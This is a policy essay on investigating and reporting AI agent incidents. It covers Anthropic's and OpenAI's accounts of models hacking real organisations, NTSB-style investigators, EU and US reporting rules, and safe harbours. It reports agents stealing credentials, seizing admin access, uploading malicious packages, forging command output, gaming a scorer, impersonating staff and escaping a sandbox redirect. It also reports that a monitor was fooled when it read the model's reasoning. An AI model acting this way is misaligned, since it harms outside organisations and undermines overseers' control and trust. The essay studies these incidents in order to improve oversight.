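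Most companies delete such records after a while to protect users' privacy and save on storage. In 2025, Anthropic kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and agreed with some customers to keep nothing. Anthropic took about two months to notice its model's false tip to the police. If a customer's agent had sent such a tip and it had gone unnoticed for as long, a 30-day log would already have been deleted. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when incidents are more likely or would be more serious, such as when an agent can spend its user's money.

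Records are harder to use when many agents work together. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems of today's agents may not let investigators trace which agent influenced which. They also list defining when a single AI incident begins and ends as an open problem, which makes it harder to decide what period an inquiry should cover.

The three groups do not separately cover managers or regulators. An investigator could use the groups to explain what the agent did, and CAST to explain why the organisation let it happen.

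### Evidence from AI systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. The assessment is a good guide to what makes evidence from AI incidents unusual.

One difference is that a model can act differently from the same starting point, because it chooses its words partly at random. In one of the incidents, a research model identified its target as a real company and stopped the attack. When Anthropic re-ran the model from that moment, it stopped in only about 5.5% of the runs. Anyone who read only the original record would have thought the model much safer than it was.

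Re-running a model allows experiments that air-crash investigators cannot do. Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task, and varied when the model saw it. Claude Mythos 5, the model involved in the most serious incident, stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. This suggests that the model kept going partly because it had already started. The method is imperfect because each re-run begins with a record that already contains the bad behaviour, and another AI has to simulate the outside computers.

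Such experiments need the original model. OpenAI locked away the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. That was a sensible way to contain a dangerous model, but it prevented the outside investigators from testing why the model had acted as it did.

A model's written reasoning can also mislead. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one of them leaked a password, which the model used to get into a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation. In July, Anthropic largely accepted that the model believed this, and described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September it withdrew that claim, saying that it should not have inferred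 what Claude believed from what Claude wrote.

Further tests had changed Anthropic's view. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly written that the system was real in about 1% of its actions. When researchers added stronger evidence at a key decision, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when told outright that the target was on the public internet. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

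Agents can also falsify the records, as some of OpenAI's did. In one transcript, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". That forgery was easy to spot, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI did not copy the message board until 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The agents could therefore have altered messages before the copy was made, though METR thought this unlikely.

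Investigators can guard against missing or altered records by comparing records from different places. METR picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant board activity. To defeat this check, an agent would have to change both sets of records consistently.

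The last difference is that AI tools do much of the reading, because there is too much for people to get through. At OpenAI, the investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, and their AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages. One of these analysts missed a large amount of the data for a chart, and another made up differences between two sets of transcripts.

The AI analysts also tended to take the side of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The analyst's write-up did not make the deception clear. METR writes that a reasonable human researcher would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but that people alone could not have done the work in the time available.

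Anthropic found a similar weakness in one of its monitors. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it accepted that the exercise was simulated and flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. Investigators could have one AI judge the actions alone and another judge them alongside the reasoning, then look closely at the cases where the two disagree. People should also read some transcripts chosen at random, because an AI analyst's highlights will leave out anything it missed.

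### Companies that investigate themselves

For its assessment, Anthropic could also search its archives, examine the inside of its models and look through its training data, which outsiders usually cannot do. A first scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January, which staff found in August while gathering transcripts for METR. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial pass of this larger set flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

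Anthropic found that the models had been reckless as well as biased, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. But the models had not worked with other agents, tried to hide what they did or pursued goals of their own. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. Anthropic warns against relying on the exact figures, partly because the tests tried to provoke bad behaviour and partly because any model that thought it was in a simulation was correct.

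Anthropic also looked for a root cause of the biased reasoning but did not find one. Milder forms appeared in about 2% to 4% of training episodes but did not increase as training went on, so training does not seem to have rewarded them directly. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced the problem in tests. This may be a partial fix, but with the cause still unknown, nobody can say how well it will hold up in later models.

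Anthropic depended heavily on AI to grade the results and could not check all the grades by hand. It also chose the questions and rated how worrying each incident was. The assessment focuses on the models and leaves most of the company's security changes to an earlier post. A CAST investigator would put as much effort into asking why the misconfiguration went unnoticed for about six months in exercises that all came from one outside supplier.

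A company can make its own findings easier to trust. Anthropic published the full Mythos 5 transcript, so other researchers can challenge its reading of the worst incident. It also signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to staff and to transcripts from outside the incidents. According to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate the key findings of its inquiry. But such advisers do not usually choose which questions the company asks.

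### Outsiders who come by invitation

OpenAI also invited two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to carry out their own inquiry. On 29 July, they agreed with the company on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, why they did it, whether they hid it, how they worked together, and whether the evaluation itself had encouraged them. OpenAI had asked for the last question and also set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July.

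The investigators took no payment except the computing credits. Under the original plan, they had only two days at OpenAI's offices and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much larger set. They also spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. This cooperation made the report much better, but OpenAI could have refused it at any point.

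OpenAI could remove anything from the report that was not already public. The investigators could describe the terms of their work and say whether important information was missing. They had sent OpenAI a private report with over 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

Critics thought these terms much too narrow. Three people had six days to study an attack by hundreds of agents, and the period they could examine excluded the days when agents took over more of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not ask whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, how it had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done something worse. They also could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its own inquiry or its planned remedies. Some critics said nobody should call the report independent,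 because METR's future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

METR had wanted a wider inquiry too. The Decoder reports that METR called for investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies would address the cause. METR accepted that such an inquiry could take weeks or months, and that narrower ones could establish basic facts sooner. In CAST's terms, the inquiry at OpenAI covered the lowest layer, the agents, and left the layers above them to the company.

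METR's main answer to such criticism, already given in a footnote to the report, was that it depends on good working relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting outsiders after future incidents. Platformer notes that OpenAI did not have to publish this much detail. Without the invitation, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

The worry is reasonable, but it also supports the critics' case. METR writes that these considerations affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions and was unusually open about the pressure, but readers cannot tell what it would have written otherwise. The problem comes from the company's power to refuse the next inquiry, so more courtesy on either side would not remove it. Some critics want the law to take that power away after a serious incident.

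Companies can offer better terms voluntarily, as Anthropic's dealings with METR show. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the older arrangement, in which METR's reviewers worked from a single internal document and Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October the company let METR's researchers use its internal systems much as employees do. According to the headline of a Japanese article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), Anthropic has no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

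The first results showed that investigators can have access to evidence without being free to publish it. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the researchers could share their main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

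Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. If the evidence stays private, safety standards have to rest on judgements that outsiders cannot examine. An insider may understand an incident better than anyone else, but other researchers need to see the evidence to correct the insider's mistakes.

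### A permanent public investigator

The National Transportation Safety Board investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and selected accidents on roads, railways, waterways and pipelines. It does not need an invitation to investigate, and its investigators can enter premises, take charge of wreckage and recordings, and subpoena documents and testimony. Congress funds the board, and the president appoints its five members with the Senate's approval.

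The NTSB still depends on the companies involved, because they know their equipment best. Under its party system, it invites organisations such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union to provide technical experts, who help to gather facts under its direction. The parties may not send lawyers. They can propose findings, but they do not take part in the board's analysis or vote on its conclusions.

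Under this arrangement, a manufacturer's experts may steer investigators away from its mistakes, especially when it faces large lawsuits. But the board has some power to discipline parties. In the Mountain View case, it removed Tesla for releasing information about the crash too early, though Tesla said it had chosen to leave. The board continued the investigation without Tesla and criticised both the company and the regulator in its final report.

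The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents but cannot fine anyone or change the rules. US law also bars its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Witnesses therefore have less reason to fear its conclusions, although regulators and prosecutors can still open their own cases. The board's influence comes mainly from its recommendations, which companies and most agencies can reject.

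An AI version of the NTSB would need some changes. The Mountain View investigation took almost two years, by which time an AI developer would have replaced the model several times. The NTSB usually publishes its first facts within about a month, and an AI board would have to rely more on these early reports. It would also need staff who understand frontier models. Ezell and colleagues point out that the regulators who can see confidential data may lack the technical skill to analyse it. A party system could help by bringing in the developer's engineers while leaving the conclusions to the board.

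An AI board could also follow aviation's approach to secrets. The NTSB is not allowed to release cockpit audio, but it can publish a transcript of the parts relevant to the accident. The board could likewise keep a model's full reasoning private and publish the passages that explain what went wrong. The board would choose those passages, whereas in OpenAI's case the company made the final decision.

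The United States has tried something similar for computer security. The Biden administration created the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly on the model of the NTSB. Its members came from government and industry and served part time, and it had no power to demand evidence. Even so, in April 2024 it concluded that a series of avoidable mistakes by Microsoft had let Chinese hackers into US officials' email, and it called the company's security culture inadequate. The board's deputy chair, a Google executive, stepped aside from that review.

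In January 2025, the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the Department of Homeland Security's advisory committees, including the board. At the time, the board was investigating how Chinese hackers had broken into US telephone companies. It was easy to dismantle because an executive order had created it, whereas Congress established the NTSB by law. But a law gives only partial protection. In May 2025, President Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, whose term had not ended.

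### How independent is an investigation?

Readers can judge an investigation's independence by asking who chooses the scope, holds the data, may publish the findings and pays for the work. Payment is the easiest to check, but unpaid investigators can still have a reason to please the company. METR took no fee from OpenAI, yet it had a reason to keep the company willing to invite it back. Control of the scope is easier to overlook, because a report can be entirely accurate and still omit the most important decision.

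| Question | What to look for | Anthropic's own assessment | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the scope? | Investigators can follow the evidence to other dates and to senior managers | Anthropic | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed on the questions | The board |
| Who holds the data? | Investigators can collect original records themselves | Anthropic | OpenAI, which supplied copies | The board can take the evidence or demand it |
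| Who may publish? | Investigators decide, within narrow limits fixed beforehand | Anthropic | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions | The board |
| Who pays? | Someone with no stake in the findings | Anthropic | No fee, but OpenAI gave about $400,000 in computing credits | Congress |

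## Reporting failures without punishing candour

Regulators and other developers can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. The company responsible usually knows first, and it has reasons to keep quiet. A useful report explains what failed, when staff noticed and which safeguards were missing, and those details could also help someone sue the company. Reporting rules therefore have to settle both which events a company must disclose and what can happen to it afterwards.

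### Who must report what

The main rules in Europe and the United States stood as follows in early December 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | By when | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants | Serious incidents | National market surveillance authorities | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | 2 August 2026, in the Act as passed in 2024 |
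| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | The European Commission's AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | August 2025; the AI Office could enforce it from 2 August 2026 |
| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
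| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incidents, as in California | The state, which has set up an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents | 72 hours | Start of 2027 |
| US federal process | Developers of advanced models | Incidents involving their models; voluntary guidance adds near misses | Federal officials, including NIST, the NSA and CISA | "Immediately" | October 2026, with no law behind it |

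Sidhu and colleagues give the European and Californian deadlines. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) gives the New York deadline and adds that Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, with the same deadline and start date. In Europe, models on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

The federal process is the newest and least settled. In September, Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House's plan for overseeing advanced models had no procedure for companies to report incidents publicly. Anthropic then disclosed that a model had filed real visa applications. According to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, this disclosure prompted the first "action" of President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force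 of senior officials. The Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy any harm quickly.

The Force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process, Hoefer writes. The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate* reports that he has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, so they may treat a request to report as an order. The Force has 120 days to make recommendations, which will reportedly cover incident reporting (Wasinger and Yang, 2026, *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*). Lasting federal rules are therefore unlikely before early 2027.

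Without a firm deadline, companies tend to finish their own inquiry before telling anyone. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked. Article 73 makes early reporting easier by letting providers file an incomplete first report and complete it later, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains.

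### The words that excluded the break-in

OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, but it may not have had to. Article 73 concerns incidents that arise from the use of high-risk systems, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), and agents in an internal test are not a high-risk product in use. Article 55 does apply to companies like OpenAI. But it also depends on the term "serious incident", which the Act defines by four kinds of harm:

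- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Nobody was hurt in the break-in, and Hugging Face soon recovered. The stolen code and credentials might count as serious harm to property, but Fischer and Presta think the definition may not cover the attack. The Commission has said serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, though its guidance is not binding. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

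It is also unclear whether the Act covers tests, because it exempts research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers think this exemption protects both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside systems during testing. The AI Office nevertheless found that the documents the two companies had volunteered were insufficient, and sent them formal requests for information in October. It was still assessing their replies on 6 December, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or January, and could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

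OpenAI's reporting has been uneven. It sent the Commission a report on a May incident in which its agents took over a German website, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* that the company filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a public store of software packages, though the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. With a threshold this unclear, OpenAI could have had an honest reason for treating the two incidents differently.

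California gave a firmer answer. An official from its Office of Emergency Services told a hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", the local news site Mission Local reports. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm. One is theft or alteration of a model's weights that results in death or injury. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. The third is loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury". OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was injured.

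The fourth kind is harder to rule out. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", even if no harm follows. The law excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", but the exclusion might not apply to ExploitGym, which was designed to elicit hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. However, the faked results that METR found were aimed at an automated scorer, and somebody would still have to show that catastrophic risk had increased.

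California does not seem to have explained how it read this clause. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The state's attorney general is investigating the hack anyway. New York has adopted California's definition, so it would probably reach the same conclusion about the same event in 2027.

The federal guidance would easily cover the break-in, because under its definition an event can be a control incident without causing any of these harms. But the agencies published that definition three months after the break-in, and no company has to follow it.

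### What happens to near misses

The EU definition covers only harm that has already happened, so it excludes near misses. Regulators in California and New York would hear of a near miss only if the deception clause applied. The next table shows what a duty to report precursors might have meant for OpenAI, counting from the day somebody at the company saw each event.

| What somebody at OpenAI knew | When | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
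|---|---|---|---|
| Agents were on the internet without permission | About 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Agents in ExploitGym were getting into other parts of the network | 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Agents had taken control of the package store | 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | 20 July | 23 July | 4 August |

The break-in began on 11 July. With a 72-hour deadline, OpenAI would have owed three reports before then, and with a 15-day deadline only one. The reports could have prevented something only if somebody had read them and acted within days, and a state emergency office may lack the expertise to do that. Writing them might still have helped, because anyone drafting the July report would have had to ask whether agents had done something similar before, and another team at the company knew that they had.

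GovAI, a think tank on AI governance, wants the law to cover such events. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, makes seven recommendations to governments:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
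4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two recommendations would close the gaps that excluded the break-in. The fourth would have spared Hugging Face a week of not knowing whose agents had attacked it. But the third and sixth could conflict, because a company that expects a report to bring in outside investigators has less reason to send one. A legislature could reduce this conflict by requiring an investigation of every serious event that comes to light, whether or not the company reported it, and limiting the safe harbour to companies that report such events themselves.

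Developers also cannot report failures they don't see, such as those that happen when other people run a model with published weights on their own machines. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) therefore argues that reports should come from everyone in the supply chain, including the businesses that deploy agents. It also criticises the RAISE Act for defining frontier models by the money and computing used to train them, because the danger from an agent depends more on its autonomy, its tools and where it operates.

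### The case against reporting everything

The first difficulty is the volume of reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares incident reporting in nine US industries, including healthcare. It cites a hospital study in which less than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. By another estimate, healthcare has up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If the same ratio held for AI, ten harmful incidents a year would come with as many as 3,000 near misses.

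The number of reports could be much higher for agents, depending on what counts as a reportable failure. If every blocked connection counted, a large evaluation could produce thousands of reports in a day, too many for a regulator to read. A regulator could instead ask for an individual report only when an agent gets past a limit, and for monthly totals of failed attempts.

Reporting also takes up staff time, especially when several authorities want the same facts in different forms. Wei and Heim point to US cybersecurity, where 22 federal agencies have at least 45 reporting requirements, some of them duplicates. An AI developer could soon have to send separate reports about one event to Brussels, California, New York and Illinois, in the week when its responders are busiest. The US Coast Guard runs a better system for environmental and transport accidents. Its National Response Center takes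 a single report and passes it to the agencies that need it. An international equivalent could also have given OpenAI a better place to report than a public inbox in Australia.

A third objection is that reports can leak. A report on how agents escaped may reveal a weakness that other companies have not yet fixed. California therefore exempts incident reports from its public records law, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. But secrecy also keeps everyone else from learning from the failure, so an agency that receives a confidential report needs to publish a redacted version once the weakness is fixed.

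The hardest problem is defensive writing. Firms that expect to be sued may deliberately keep fewer records, leaving investigators less to work from. They may also exploit vaguely worded rules. When US rules did not make clear which documents about safety defects carmakers had to hand over, some manufacturers gave confusing answers or denied that a problem affected safety. One of them later recalled cars for the problem the regulator had identified.

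The wording of a law can measurably change its effect. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. Kesari (2023) found that consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole, and that mandatory reporting to state attorneys general reduced complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average.

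These objections are strong against a duty to report every anomaly, but much weaker against a duty to report only when an agent gets out of its sandbox, takes over a system or uses somebody else's credentials. Such events are still rare enough for people to read every report, and a company can usually tell whether one has happened without asking a lawyer.

### Learning and liability

Wei and Heim distinguish between reporting for learning, which requires people to admit mistakes freely, and reporting for accountability, which requires consequences for the mistakes they admit. Few systems manage both, because fear of a fine discourages the reports that people would learn from.

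A simple calculation shows how strong the incentive to stay silent can be. Suppose that an incident would cost a company an amount L in lawsuits and penalties if it became known. If the company hides it and somebody finds out, the company pays L plus a fine F for hiding it. Let d be the chance that somebody finds out. A company that cares only about money will report when

d × (L + F) > L

or, equivalently, when d is greater than L ÷ (L + F). A safe harbour reduces what the company pays if it reports, but not what it pays if it hides the incident. In the table, L is an invented $10 million, and the safe harbour halves it.

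| Fine for hiding the incident | Reporting pays if the chance of discovery exceeds | With the safe harbour |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 91% | 45% |
| $40 million | 20% | 10% |

The first row uses the maximum civil penalty under SB 53, which the law firm Latham & Watkins gives as $1 million. At that level, a selfish company would report only what was almost certain to come out anyway. The EU's maximum is 3% of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, which would make reporting worthwhile even at a 2% chance of discovery. But the incident would have to fall clearly under the Act, and regulators rarely impose the maximum. Companies also care about their reputation and their staff, and several have disclosed incidents that no law required them to report.

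Legal protection seems to matter to people deciding whether to report an incident. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the courts could not demand the report as evidence. The Commission's template for general-purpose models offers less protection. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the template makes clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. A lawyer could presumably still use the facts in the report, though.

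A safe harbour can also be too broad. If reporting the break-in had cancelled any claim Hugging Face had against OpenAI, the victim would have had to bear its own losses. It would be fairer to reduce the regulator's penalties and keep the report out of court, while letting victims sue on evidence they obtain in other ways. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes liability protection for those who report, along with a financial incentive. Developers joining a voluntary scheme would pay a deposit and get it back in stages as they took part in good faith.

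The US government has sent mixed signals about liability. The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). More recently, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software vendor Emergent. The two positions are compatible if the limit applies only to penalties from regulators. SB 53 also has a safe harbour, but its purpose is different. It lets a developer that meets an approved federal standard count as meeting California's.

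### What aviation offers in return for a report

The best-known attempt to resolve the conflict is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which pilots, air traffic controllers and others can use to report their own mistakes. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, chose NASA to run the system, and NASA has no power to punish people who report. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports for enforcement.

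The protection is limited. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it can still put the violation on record. But under its published policy it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
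- The person sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

ASRS has received more than two million reports since it began in 1975, or roughly 40,000 a year. Wei and Heim credit its success to these protections and to the FAA's decision to involve the industry early in the design. NASA regularly warns the industry about hazards, sometimes using information that no other source had provided.

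Similar terms might have suited OpenAI's case. They would have protected a prompt report of the unauthorised internet access in May, but not a report of the break-in, because by then the agents had harmed another company. Developers would therefore be protected only for reports made while there was still time to prevent harm to others. A developer that kept having the same near miss would lose this protection under the five-year condition.

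### Would it work for a few rivals?

The American railway regulator set up a similar programme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. NASA's neutrality was evidently not enough, because companies also need to see that somebody uses their reports.

AI adds further difficulties. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies build the most capable models. A report about agents that set up a message board during a hacking evaluation would identify its source to anyone who follows the industry, even with the company's name removed. Developers also compete over the details that would make a report useful, such as how they trained the model. Strong unions help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, but the AI industry has almost no unions. Wei and Heim also warn that an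 AI regulator that copied the FAA's close relationship with airlines could be captured by the companies it regulates.

The leading developers have agreed to share some information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the agreement covers exploitable flaws, attacks on the developers' models and dangerous capabilities, but that it is unclear how the companies use the agreement. An agent's attack on an outsider does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

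Another approach would take advantage of the small number of AI companies. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the companies it insures, that would set standards and have members review one another's incidents. Because each member would help pay for the others' failures, it would have a reason to ask hard questions. However, members might use the reviews to learn rivals' trade secrets, or go easy on one another to keep embarrassing failures private.

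A system like ASRS could also work for individual AI employees. There are too few AI companies for any of them to stay anonymous, but they employ thousands of people, so a neutral agency could protect an engineer's identity even if everyone guessed the employer. The person who saw agents on the internet in May could have sent such an agency a short report without asking a manager. People on small teams would be harder to protect, since only two or three people may know about a particular test.

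### Candour inside the company

A company can report a failure only if someone inside it speaks up. SB 53 requires developers to maintain channels for whistleblowers and forbids retaliation. An employee whose rights are violated can sue the company and recover legal fees. California keeps employees' reports out of its public records, according to the law firm Sidley. The law also prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although Wilson Sonsini (2025) notes an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

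The whistleblower rules protect staff only if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of SB 53 to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone in the company with the power to deal with it. They don't cover reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. An employee worried about a near miss may also struggle to show that it amounts to a catastrophic danger.

Disputes about what staff may tell an evaluator can be hard to judge. Suppose a developer dismisses a safety researcher who gave an outside evaluator details of a near miss. The company says the researcher broke its rules on sensitive information, while the researcher says the evaluator needed the details to do its work.

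Both sides could be partly right, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing safety work in good faith. To decide between them, outsiders would need to know what the researcher shared, whether the rules clearly forbade it, and how the company had treated other staff who did the same. A company needs some control over sensitive information, because a careless disclosure could expose customers or help an attacker.

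Even if the company was right, the dismissal could make other staff more cautious with evaluators. Before mentioning a problem, they would think about what happened to their colleague, and they might know few of the details. The company could reduce this effect by letting somebody independent of its managers review the case, and by telling staff in writing what they may share with an evaluator without asking first.

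### When both sides publish

Two small organisations offer an example of candour that no law required. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a test that Trajectory Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, ran in October. The firm gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that runs AI benchmarks, for answers that did not exist. They looked for hidden parts of the site, tried to break into its database and impersonated Epoch's staff by name and job title.

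Trajectory redirected the agents to a local copy of the site. They worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's numerical address and went back. This happened twice. Nobody was harmed, so no law in the table above would clearly have required a report. In November, the two organisations published their own accounts on the same day. Trajectory described its mistakes in detail, including a gap in supervision when a manager went on medical leave. Epoch proposed that evaluators should, at a minimum, get informed consent before a test, monitor it while it runs, and report fully afterwards.

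Neely thinks each organisation was candid largely because it knew the other would publish. He expects future AI rules to draw on such reports, which he compares to the safety records that insurers built up for ships and electrical goods before governments regulated them. He concedes that two reports are thin evidence, and that both organisations had reputations to protect. They also had less to lose than a company with a valuable model to release.

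Paired reports are more useful than a single one because readers can compare them and notice what one side left out. A regulator could encourage paired reports by requiring developers to tell affected outsiders promptly and by leaving those outsiders free to publish. But this works only if the agents affect somebody outside the company. When OpenAI's agents built their first message board in May, nobody outside the company could have published a second account.

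## Making the lessons last and spread

A failure report helps only if it leads to lasting change. Several researchers have tried to measure how often this happens in industries that keep good records of accidents. Most found that organisations learn from serious failures, though the effect can fade within a few years.

### Do organisations learn from failure?

Management researchers Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 attempted orbital rocket launches between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. *Making the Most of Failure*, strategy+business' summary of their 2010 paper, reports that organisations with past failures were less likely to fail on later launches than those with none. The researchers estimated that after a year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. Organisations learned little from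 near misses.

These percentages come from a statistical model, since nobody tested what the engineers remembered. Organisations that gave up after a few failures also drop out of the data, so those that remain may have been better learners from the start.

Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, asked which accidents teach airlines the most. They took 1,346 accidents and incidents at 310 US airlines between 1983 and 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 types. They then scored the variety of the causes:

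variety = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of causes of type i. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, while one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10.

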